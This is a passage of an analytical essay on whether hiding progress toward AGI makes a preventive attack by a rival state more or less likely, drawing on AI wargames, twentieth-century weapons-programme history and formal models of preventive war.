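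Brundage agrees that uncertainty is dangerous, but he takes the opposite view of speed and thinks rapid progress makes the danger worse. He expects intense competition and the many military uses of civilian AI to feed worst-case assumptions. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of work on deterrence, diplomacy and measures to build confidence between the two militaries, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government might then believe it was about to pass a point of no return and feel it had to act on incomplete information.

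Their disagreement is partly about how the hazard of an attack changes with the pace of progress. In the earlier illustration, the hazard was 0.4% a month over 24 months. If faster development cut the uncertain period to 12 months, the total risk would fall only if the monthly hazard stayed below 0.8%. Kreps's argument requires the hazard to rise proportionally less than the pace of progress. Powell's model of the commitment problem gives reason to doubt this, because large, rapid shifts in power are the most likely to provoke a preventive war. The hazard might stay low enough if rivals could see the progress clearly, but under concealment each month would bring a bigger change that they could not measure.

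Kreps and Brundage also started from very different forecasts. In 2025 Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which would make the uncertain period very long and give a reason to shorten it. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has made Kreps's estimate look too long. If the uncertain period will be short anyway, speeding up saves little time and still has all the disadvantages that Brundage describes.

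Kreps has another reason to expect the danger to fall once AGI arrives. She imagines governments using it to simulate how others would interpret a blockade, sanctions or a military exercise, which could correct the misreadings that turn disputes into crises. Mueller doubts that AGI would help much with the most important prediction, whether a state will go to war. He thinks such decisions will be among the hardest things for it to forecast because they involve so many factors and there are few past cases to learn from. A state that had built its AGI in secret would also struggle to persuade others to trust its simulations.

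### What people do in exercises

Researchers have run games and exercises in which people must respond to uncertain news about AI. In RAND's Day After AGI series, participants play senior American officials who must advise the president during a crisis. When team member Rich Girven described the series, it had covered nine scenarios in 52 two-hour sessions.

Two Moonshots is the scenario closest to the problem of concealment. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of it. Participants first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asked the government for support because its system had crossed a performance threshold it claimed was AGI. Someone playing the National Security Advisor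 led the discussion, and participants considered options from their staffs before making a recommendation.

Participants had to decide how far to believe two claims. China's 12-month deadline implied that AGI was close, and the American company said outright that it had arrived. Participants relied on other people's word about their own country's AI almost as much as about China's. They wanted the government to understand advanced AI both at home and abroad, and to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would give whoever had it a lasting advantage.

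Participants gave different advice in response to the same news. How seriously they considered options that might damage stability between the United States and China depended on how much advantage they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain. Those who expected a large advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Participants also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they defined AGI differently. If real officials behave like this, the leading country needs to know who will be advising a rival's government and what those advisers already believe about AI, as well as what the rival knows, to predict its reaction.

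*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of another exercise, in which participants had even less information because they did not know who had caused the crisis. The responses they favoured depended on whom they held responsible, and a response suited to one culprit was incompatible with one suited to another. The victim of covert sabotage against an AI project could also have to choose a response without knowing who was responsible.

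None of this establishes whether concealment makes an attack more likely. Every group in Two Moonshots learned of the Chinese programme, and no group had heard only rumours or had seen test results. RAND's main findings concern how to judge and respond to claims about AGI, not whether the United States should tell China about the company's breakthrough. CNAS's proposed exercise on American intervention against a Chinese AGI project could reveal more about concealment if its organisers gave some groups detailed evidence of Chinese progress and others almost none.

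The participants were also playing American officials, and Chinese leaders might reason differently. They did not have to live with the results of a war, and the two-hour exercise gave them time to argue but not to collect more intelligence, which is probably the first thing a worried government would do.

In the game Intelligence Rising, players act as rivals, including governments such as China's and the United States'. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time. They also found that technology companies in the game tended to stress safety to governments but often gave it a lower priority internally. A government that relied on its companies' accounts could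 therefore be wrong about its own country's AI, and repeat the error when it tried to reassure a rival.

The findings come from *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), which draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. The games are useful evidence that players find the idea of an attack plausible, but they do not show how often real governments would attack. Players also know that radically powerful AI is possible in the world of the game, while a real government might not believe it is possible.

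### Rivals that do not believe in AGI

The best argument for concealment is that a rival has no reason to attack a project it has not noticed or does not think will succeed. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, since nobody has seen it, and that such complacency "may reduce the risk of preventive war". They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power to stop it from doing something that looks harmless. But they think a government might accept a risk of nuclear war to stop a rival, as the United States did over the missiles in Cuba, if it could see that the rival's AI had begun an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better versions of themselves.

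The silence calculation gives the same result. If a rival initially puts the chance of a breakthrough at 2% instead of 20%, even the most suspicious kind of silence in the table raises its estimate only to about 16%, far below the threshold for attack. A dramatic public demonstration could raise the estimate past that threshold in a day. When a rival is sceptical and the leader has something that would convince it, hiding that thing clearly lowers the immediate risk.

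China may be such a rival, as the assessments by Mazarr and CNAS suggested. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are pursuing other kinds of progress because of the government's priorities and constraints on their industry.

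This is weaker evidence of calm than it may seem. A government that thinks AI is governable may worry less about an American system escaping control, but more about what the Americans will do with a system that obeys them. Public statements are also a poor guide to private fears, because a state considering sabotage would have no reason to announce that it took American progress seriously.

If scepticism about AGI keeps the peace, the leading country should avoid weakening it. Mueller advises a country that is ahead not to oversell AGI's military and coercive potential when its rival is insecure. A government can do this without concealing its progress, by being modest about what AGI will do while being open about what its models can do now. He concedes that the American government has fairly little say in how AGI is portrayed. Most of the claims come from companies and individuals who want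 investment and so have strong reasons to make AGI sound as powerful as possible. The government has not always tried to sound modest either. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Events outside the leader's control could change a rival's mind, such as another company releasing a startling model or an employee defecting. If such an event raised the rival's initial estimate from 2% to 20%, the same silence that had previously raised it to only 16% would now raise it to 69%, although the hidden project had not changed. The rival would have to reconsider months of missing information all at once, and might wonder what else it had overlooked. Success in the rival's own laboratories could have the same effect. If a Chinese team came close to AGI, its government would have good reason to think the Americans had too, however well they had kept the secret.

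## What happened when weapons programmes were hidden?

Governments hid weapons programmes from one another throughout the twentieth century. Archives, defectors and inspectors have since revealed much of this secret work, so historians can compare what leaders believed at the time with what was true.

### The atomic bomb, in print and in silence

In early 1939 physicists around the world learned that a uranium nucleus could split when a neutron struck it. If each split released more neutrons, these could split further nuclei in a chain reaction and perhaps cause an enormous explosion. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wanted laboratories outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject and share their results privately. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs how close he came to succeeding.

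Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's first approach with "Nuts!", but in March he agreed to delay the group's papers. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a laboratory in Washington agreed to withhold future results. Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted that anyone could keep the secret. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, expected someone else to publish first, and needed recognition to raise money for nuclear power. An inaccurate American press release had also convinced his team that the main result was already public.

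In April 1939, French physicists published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. Scientists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments, and officially supported research began in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union. Szilard's plan to keep such results secret had needed every capable laboratory to join, so one refusal was enough to ruin it. Even complete agreement might have delayed this research by only a few months, because German chemists had discovered fission.

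Secrecy worked better the following year. Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, which meant it could be used to build a reactor. Columbia withheld the result over Fermi's angry objections. German scientists then measured carbon's absorption incorrectly, gave up on carbon and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. By the summer of 1940, a committee of American physicists was screening papers on fission before publication, without a government order.

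In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a physicist serving as a Red Army lieutenant, read some recent foreign journals and noticed the silence about nuclear research. According to Scientific Russia's short biographical article *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded from this that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

Moscow had other evidence besides Flyorov's famous letter. In February 1941, Maslov had already argued in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) that recent research, most of it published abroad, pointed to a possible chain reaction. Soviet spies were also reporting on the British and American work. Stalin started only a small programme, in late 1942 or early 1943, and in 1944 its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, was still complaining to the secret police chief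 about a lack of support. Soviet physicists had learned from published research that a bomb might be possible. Flyorov knew the field well enough to notice when papers stopped appearing, which suggested that somebody was building one.

### The German bomb that did not exist

The Allies could not see a German bomb project but assumed one existed. The fear was reasonable in 1939 and motivated many of the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project. But in June 1942 Germany decided against a full-scale effort, according to the essay *Are you really in a race?*. German scientists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the work would have used materials and labour that the arms industry needed elsewhere.

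The Allies did not know about the German decision and later attacked the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway, which made Germany's heavy water. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes a failed British commando raid in 1942, a bombing in November 1943 that set production back by a few months, and the sinking of a ferry carrying heavy water in 1944.

In November 1944 Alsos, an American intelligence mission following the Allied armies across Europe, found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. The papers showed that Germany had no bomb and had not even built a working reactor. The Manhattan Project did not slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned that the Germans had given up, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. By then the project had other purposes, including the war against Japan and the balance of power with the Soviet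 Union.

Germany could hardly have corrected the Allies' mistaken belief that it was building a bomb. In the middle of a war, it had no reason to tell them the truth, and they would have been foolish to take its word. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that the Allies' fear may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade, though that figure depends on a guess about what the United States would have spent on such a project in peacetime.

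### The case for telling Moscow

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and soon became convinced that the Soviet Union would learn about the bomb whatever the Allies did. He thought they should tell Stalin about it before using it, without giving technical details, and propose international control. He put this to Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, but Churchill was hostile. In September the two leaders agreed in writing to keep the project secret and to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

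In June 1945 a committee of scientists in Chicago, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, wrote to the government about the bomb. The Franck Report warned that Soviet scientists could repeat the American work within a few years, however well the Americans kept their secrets. It added that a surprise attack on Japan would make other countries less willing to trust the United States when it proposed controls. The committee wanted the bomb demonstrated in a desert or on a barren island. The government's scientific advisers, who included Fermi, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, but they favoured telling the Soviet Union and other allies about the weapon before it was used. At Potsdam in July, President Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin showed little interest, because his spies had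 already told him far more.

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, tried again in September, urging Truman to approach Moscow directly. He had come to believe that Soviet suspicion would grow if the Americans negotiated while wearing the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip". The cabinet split. Opponents did not want to give up an advantage for an uncertain return, and many officials expected the American monopoly to last for years. General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. That same month a Soviet clerk defected in Ottawa with evidence of a spy ring, which made it even harder to recommend trusting the Soviets.

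Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who worked at Los Alamos, passed details of the plutonium bomb to Moscow. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. American intelligence had thought mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet test.

Telling Stalin earlier probably would not have prevented the arms race, since he knew about the American project and was building a rival one well before Hiroshima. Bohr and Stimson were more concerned with how he found out. Stalin learned about the bomb from his spies while his allies were keeping it from him, which gave him little reason to believe later offers of cooperation. *Are you really in a race?* attributes the failure of early proposals for control to both a lack of American interest and Stalin's distrust, and his distrust would probably have remained even if he had been told earlier.

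The Soviet Union may have gained more from hiding its weapons programme than any other state. Until 1949 the United States was the only nuclear power and could have attacked the Soviet programme without facing nuclear retaliation. It felt little urgency because it thought a Soviet bomb was years away. Fuhrmann notes that some Americans called for preventive strikes in the 1950s. By then the Soviet Union could retaliate. Burdette and Demelash find that a state is relatively more likely to fight to keep a monopoly, which suggests that the secret was worth keeping. But there is no sign that Truman would have attacked even if he had known when the Soviet bomb would be ready.

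### The missile gap

Ten years later the Soviet Union was hiding weakness. It tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite in October. Premier Nikita Khrushchev said his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". In November the Gaither Report, written by a panel of advisers to President Eisenhower, warned of a coming Soviet lead.

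*Are you really in a race?* draws mostly on the memoirs of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, to describe the forecasts that followed. In 1958 the US Air Force and the CIA thought the Soviets could have several hundred ICBMs as early as 1959 if they rushed, would almost certainly have them by 1960 or 1961, and would have thousands later in the decade. An attack with several hundred missiles could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground.

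American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960. Ellsberg recalled a new estimate in 1961 of exactly four operational Soviet ICBMs, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. The formal estimate of September 1961 was 10 to 25 launchers. Khrushchev had decided in 1958 not to build up his first ICBMs rapidly.

The United States reacted to the imagined threat by building weapons. It had already done this in the mid-1950s, when American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had hundreds of long-range bombers. The Soviets had 30 of one much-feared model in 1956 and built only 93 in total, while the American bomber fleet grew to more than 2,500. In the 1960s the United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Belief in a missile gap made such a programme easier to justify, but the government deployed most of these missiles after it knew that the gap did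 not exist, so mistaken intelligence cannot explain all of the deployment.

American secrecy also helped sustain the fear. U-2 spy planes had flown over parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding a large missile force. Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, but he could not show the public why without revealing the flights. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960.

If Khrushchev had admitted how few missiles he had, he would have revealed how easily an American first strike might disarm him. In October 1961 a senior American official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced in a speech that the United States was far ahead. Khrushchev had just withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, and *Are you really in a race?* argues that he took the speech as a deliberate humiliation, which may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. The paper also treats the huge Soviet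 nuclear test nine days after the speech as a response, but Khrushchev had announced the test before the speech. The truth about the missiles ended the American fear of a surprise attack, but it left Khrushchev exposed and looking for a way to catch up.

### The Soviet biological programme

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and the country then destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and then secretly expanded its programme into the largest in history, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

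According to *Are you really in a race?*, the Soviet Union pursued biological weapons at least partly because it mistakenly believed that the United States was secretly doing the same. The Soviets thought the Americans were ahead in genetics and assumed they would cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States had announced that it had ended its programme, but the treaty had no inspections to confirm this. Proving that a state has no weapon is harder than proving that it has one, because it means opening every place where one could be. The belief was also convenient for Soviet scientists and officers whose budgets depended on an American threat, so better evidence might not have ended the programme.

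Western governments had reasons to suspect that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme. Anthrax leaked from a military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. But outsiders did not understand the size of the programme until one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. The American and British governments then put private pressure on Moscow, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme, visited former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991 and later wrote that he had found no sign of a weapons programme there.

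Concealment protected the Soviet programme from diplomatic pressure for well over a decade. It probably had little effect on the risk of a military attack, which Soviet nuclear weapons already made very unlikely. The greater danger came from the Soviet assumption that the Americans were cheating, which led the Soviet Union to race when the United States was not racing.

### How often states attack nuclear programmes

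Research on attacks against nuclear programmes is the closest thing to a statistical record of preventive action. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) analyses 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Many came in clusters during wars that had begun for other reasons, such as the Iran-Iraq War in the 1980s, so the average of about one every four years is misleading. Fuhrmann describes only two as bolts from the blue, Israel's bombings of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and of a Syrian reactor in 2007.

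*Attacking the Atom* finds that peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's nuclear programme. Wartime attacks were less successful, partly because the attackers often did not know where the most important sites were. In 1991 some Iraqi nuclear facilities survived weeks of American bombing because the United States did not know that they existed or where they were. Hiding a site can therefore protect it even when everyone knows about the programme. The paper also finds that the attacks that worked came well before the target was close to a bomb, so concealment should matter most in a programme's early years.

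Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, examined every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Three things made this more likely: a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic target, and divergent foreign policy interests. Neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to deter states.

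Individual cases suggest that the likely consequences of an attack do affect whether governments carry it out. India drew back from bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta partly because it feared condemnation, and the United States decided that the consequences of attacking Chinese and North Korean sites would be too severe. This effect may not show up in the statistics because they group attacks that leaders only considered with attacks that happened, so a government that held back at the last moment is counted with those that attacked.

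Every non-nuclear state in Fuhrmann's survey that suffered an attack was undemocratic, and he thinks opaque institutions are one reason other states found them threatening. In 2006 President George W. Bush cited Iran's "non-transparent" government as a reason to deny it the bomb. A closed political system may alarm rivals before they suspect it of hiding anything in particular. But there could be a simpler explanation, which is that the states that carried out most of these attacks had mostly undemocratic enemies.

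### Osirak and the Syrian reactor

Iraq did not hide its Osirak reactor. France had supplied it for peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, had placed it under safeguards, meaning inspections to detect military use. Israel bombed it anyway in June 1981. A reactor can make plutonium for weapons as well as serve research, and Saddam Hussein's hostile statements made the peaceful explanation hard for Israelis to believe. Inspectors could report what Iraq was doing with the reactor, but could not guarantee what it would do later.

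Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by much, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium. *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on Iraqi sources, goes further and finds that the attack led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme. Outsiders had been able to inspect the reactor, but they could not inspect this programme. Iraq had to take a slower and more difficult technical route, and the programme was very inefficient, but a decade later it was close to being able to build a bomb.

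Syria tried secrecy from the beginning. It built a reactor at al Kibar, in the eastern desert, with North Korean help and without telling the IAEA. In 2007 Israel obtained convincing evidence that the site was a reactor, and Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President Bush to destroy it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused, because an attack without warning or public justification would cause "severe blowback". Israel destroyed the reactor that September, before it had begun to operate.

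After Israel's attack, Syria bulldozed the ruins and denied that there had been a reactor. Few leaders condemned Israel. Syria could not easily seek sympathy for losing a reactor it said had never existed, and both governments' silence made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. Concealment had therefore made the attack less risky for Israel. It had also left no time for alternatives, because Israel found the reactor when it was nearly finished. Discovery years earlier could have allowed inspections or negotiations.

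### Iraq in 2003

By 2003 Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme and no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. It had destroyed most of its illegal weapons in 1991, but did much of this in secret and kept poor records, so it could not account for everything inspectors knew it had once possessed. The United States struck an enrichment plant with missiles in January 1993 to punish Iraq for obstructing inspections, and bombed Iraq again, with Britain, in December 1998.

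Saddam Hussein let weapons inspectors return to Iraq in late 2002, and they made hundreds of visits without finding an active programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Investigators later concluded that Saddam had wanted Iran to remain unsure whether he had banned weapons. American officials saw the same ambiguity and assumed he did. A government that hides its weakness from one enemy may therefore convince another that it is dangerous.

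If Iraq had destroyed its weapons in front of inspectors in 1991, that openness could have made a difference. By 2003 it had deceived them so often that new access was not very persuasive. The American government also had other reasons to want Saddam gone, which no inspection could have removed.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

An attack can disrupt inspections, as happened in Iran. On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the attack about a week later.

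When Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear programme, neither was responding to evidence that Iran was building a bomb. Associated Press' *America's spies say Iran wasn't building a nuclear weapon* (2025) reported that the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress earlier that year that Iran was not building one, and that President Trump dismissed the assessment. Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* notes that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, also said he had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. But inspectors had documented 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade and enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. This transparency revealed Iran's capability but did not establish how it intended to use it.

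Iran then kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. On 27 February 2026, the IAEA said it could not verify whether Iran had suspended enrichment. Scientific American's *U.S.'s and Israel's war with Iran leaves uranium stockpiles uncertain* reports that satellite images from January suggested Iran might be recovering uranium at Isfahan. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's supreme leader. Trump said Iran had tried to rebuild its programme, but in March Gabbard's office told the Senate in written testimony that there had been "no efforts" to rebuild enrichment (Al-Monitor, 2026).

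The lack of inspections made Trump's claim harder for outsiders to disprove. But inspections might not have prevented the second war, because American intelligence had already reached a more reassuring conclusion than the president's. Iran's missiles were also a concern, and the director of the CIA said the country was rebuilding them at an "alarming" rate.

The attacks caused only a limited delay. Before June 2025, US intelligence thought that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and afterwards it thought that Iran would need about nine months to a year, according to Middle East Eye (2026). Two months of renewed war in 2026 did not change the estimate. In June 2026, American officials described a draft agreement under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, but inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites by November.

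By then the IAEA did not know where Iran's undeclared capability was, or even exactly where its declared plant was. Iran said it could not discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on the programme, and wanted assurances that nobody would misuse what inspectors learned. Western governments called this "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). A state in Iran's position has some reason to fear that its enemies will use inspectors' reports to choose targets, but refusing inspections also gives them reason to suspect the worst.

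### Programmes that escaped attack

Many nuclear programmes led other states to plan attacks that they never carried out. Fuhrmann's survey includes these cases, in which the target did not yet have nuclear weapons or had not shown that it had them.

| Who considered an attack | Target | When | What stopped or replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | Early 1960s | Fear of the military costs |
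| Egypt | Israel | 1967 | Israel attacked Egypt first |
| Soviet Union | South Africa | 1970s | The United States would not help |
| India and Pakistan | Each other | 1982 to 1987 | India feared condemnation, among other costs |
| South Korea and the United States | North Korea | 1991 to 1994 | Fear of the costs, then an agreement |

Israel is the best-known example of successful ambiguity. It built a reactor at Dimona with French help, misled American officials about its purpose, and has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Ambiguity let the United States avoid a public confrontation with an ally and gave Arab governments less reason to demand a bomb of their own. Egypt still planned to attack the reactor in 1967, Libya looked for partners to do so after the Osirak raid, and Iraq fired Scud missiles at it in 1991 and missed. Israel's enemies knew roughly where the reactor was and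 what it was for, so a strong air force, powerful friends and eventually the weapons themselves probably did more to protect it than secrecy did.

South Africa nearly failed to keep its nuclear weapons programme secret. In the 1970s the Soviet Union noticed apparent preparations for a nuclear test and asked the United States to help attack an important South African nuclear plant. The United States was not interested. South Africa went on to build six bombs, dismantled them, and disclosed them publicly only in 1993.

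### What the record leaves out

None of this research would include a weapons programme that stayed completely secret. The world knows about South Africa's bombs because its president announced them, and it learned the scale of the Soviet biological programme from defectors. Bennett similarly argues that the known nuclear close calls are a biased and incomplete sample because governments classify so much of the evidence.

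Historians can count only the hidden programmes that were discovered, which can make concealment look more dangerous than it is. Suppose that 20 states hide weapons programmes, and that rivals discover eight of them and attack four of those eight. A historian who knew only about the eight would conclude that half of all hidden programmes end in an attack, when the true share is one in five. Gaps in the record can also have the opposite effect, by hiding cases where openness prevented an attack. If a state opens its programme to inspectors and a worried neighbour quietly drops its plans to attack, there may be no record that those plans existed.

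The effect of secrecy is also hard to separate from its causes. States that expect an attack hide more, so secrecy and attacks would be correlated even if hiding made no difference. There are perhaps two dozen serious nuclear cases, many involving the same few Middle Eastern countries, which is too few to separate the two statistically.

### How AI differs from bombs and missiles

An atomic bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a state must build distinctive plants to make either. Inspectors with access can weigh the material, so the IAEA could state Iran's stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram. AI has no equivalent quantity to measure, because even a perfect count of chips would leave the strength of the models uncertain.

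Bomb tests and missile sites could be detected from a distance. American aircraft picked up fallout from the first Soviet test within days, and satellite photographs of launch sites later showed that the "missile gap", a feared Soviet lead in missiles, did not exist. Photographs could not show whether a laboratory's models have begun to improve themselves, so both mistaken fears of a rival's lead and real secrets could last much longer in AI.

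An attack would also have different effects. A bombed reactor takes years to replace, but a laboratory can copy a model to another site in hours, so an attacker would have to destroy the chips or keep attacking. Spies could also gain more from an AI programme. Soviet agents stole a design for the bomb, but the Soviet Union still needed years to build plants to produce the plutonium. A thief who copied an AI model would need only computers to run it.

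Unlike a half-built bomb, which is useless, an unfinished AI project may already be earning money, helping an army and speeding up research on its successor. The attacks that delayed nuclear programmes worked because they came early, but an AI project has no obvious early stage when it is both identifiable and harmless. By the time a rival is convinced of the danger, the work may have spread through the whole economy.

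The most important difference between these cases and AI may be that the main rivals in AI, the United States and China, both have large nuclear arsenals. Almost every state whose nuclear facilities were attacked had no nuclear weapons. The main exception is Israel, whose Dimona site Iraq tried and failed to hit. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear sites in 1969, five years after China's first test, but did not. Judging by the air raids on Iraq, Syria and Iran would therefore probably overstate the risk of an open attack on American or Chinese data centres.

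Covert sabotage may be a better guide to what a leading AI project would face. Around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet damaged roughly a thousand of Iran's enrichment machines, and Iranian engineers reportedly blamed the failures on faulty equipment at first. At least four countries have also captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists in nine national nuclear programmes, according to a Georgia Tech count. Historians are likely to undercount such operations because the attackers rarely admit to them.

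## When does hiding progress lower the risk of attack, and when does it raise it?

Secrecy may have helped the Soviet Union finish its first bomb undisturbed, and it contributed to the invasion of Iraq in 2003. There is too little historical evidence to tell which of these cases a hidden AI project would resemble, but formal models of preventive war can show what that depends on.

### Building in secret

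Powell's model of the commitment problem takes the rise in one state's power as given. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a state can decide not to make. In their model, a state first decides whether to invest in a new military capability. A rival then receives a signal, which may fail to reveal an investment, and decides whether to attack to stop the state from gaining the capability. If the state invested and the rival doesn't attack, the balance of power shifts.

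The rival weighs the shift it expects against the cost of a war. In simplified form, it attacks when

r × Δ > c,

where r is the probability it gives to the investment having taken place, Δ is what it would lose from the shift, and c is what a preventive war would cost it. If the shift would cost it 40% of what is at stake and a war would cost it 10%, it attacks once r exceeds 25%.

Debs and Monteiro conclude that peace prevails when the rival can observe the investment perfectly. The rival is then never in doubt, so r is either zero or 100%. The state knows that investing would bring an attack, so it doesn't invest, and the rival has no reason to fight. When the rival might miss the investment, the state may be tempted to build in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. The rival understands this temptation, so it may attack without conclusive evidence, and it will sometimes attack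 a state that has built nothing.

An example much simpler than the published model shows how often this could happen. It uses the numbers above and assumes that the state loses 5% by investing and 20% by being attacked. The rival discovers half of all investments and never has a false alarm. Neither side can then follow a fixed plan. If the state never invested, the rival would not attack without evidence, so the state could gain by investing. If the state always invested, the rival would always attack, and the state would do better not to invest. In equilibrium, the state invests 40% of the time, and a rival with no evidence attacks half the time.

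| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| The rival attacks a state that has invested | 30% |
| The rival attacks a state that has not invested | 30% |
| The state invests and gets away with it | 10% |
| The state does not invest and the rival does not attack | 30% |

Half of these wars are mistakes, and better intelligence would prevent all of them, even if it were imperfect. Once the rival's chance of discovering an investment rises above 58%, building in secret is not worth the risk, so the state stops investing and the rival no longer needs to attack on suspicion. Mistakes become more common when the rival loses less from a war. If it lost 5% instead of 10%, the chance of an attack on a state that had not invested would rise from 30% to 39%, even though the state would invest less often.

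Transparency brings peace in this model because the state gives up the weapon. This doesn't describe a country well if its companies are building AI to make money and its government wants them to win. If such a leader will go ahead whatever its rival threatens, openness only confirms the rival's fears, and hiding may be the only way to keep r below the point of attack. Secrecy is most harmful to a leader that is willing to stop short of what its rival fears, because the rival could attack it for something it hasn't done.

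Uncertainty can also make a rival less likely to fight. Most models of the commitment problem assume that states know how much power is about to shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* assumes instead that they estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. It finds that commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the usual models predict. A rival that sees steady public progress in AI may expect that pace to continue. This would protect a hidden project that was moving faster, at least until the rival saw evidence that didn't fit that expectation.

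### How long a rival waits

A rival worried about a project can also wait and see. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe model a state that watches another's two-stage nuclear programme over many years and, if there is no agreement to stop it, attacks when success seems imminent. The watching state attacks if it learns that the programme has reached the second stage or goes too long without news. Evidence that the programme is still in the first stage restarts the wait.

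Suspicion grows in this model even when silence is perfectly normal, because each quiet year gives the programme another chance to advance. The formula in Bas and Coe can be written in terms of a, the yearly chance of completing the first stage, and b, the yearly chance of completing the second. After i years without news, the odds that the programme is in its second stage are

a × (α + α² + … + αⁱ), where α = (1 − b) / (1 − a).

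Suppose a is 20%. If the second stage is slow, with b at 10%, the probability that the programme has reached it is 18% after one silent year and 52% after four, and keeps rising towards 100%. If the second stage is quick, with b at 40%, the probability is only 29% after four silent years and never exceeds 37.5%.

Suspicion levels off in the second case because Bas and Coe assume that everyone finds out at once when a state gets the bomb. If the last stage is quick, a programme that had reached it would probably have finished by now, so the absence of a bomb suggests that the programme hasn't got that far. Rivals couldn't infer the same about AI, since a laboratory could finish a very powerful system in secret. If completion can be hidden, the same numbers give a 59% chance, after four silent years, that the programme has got beyond its first stage.

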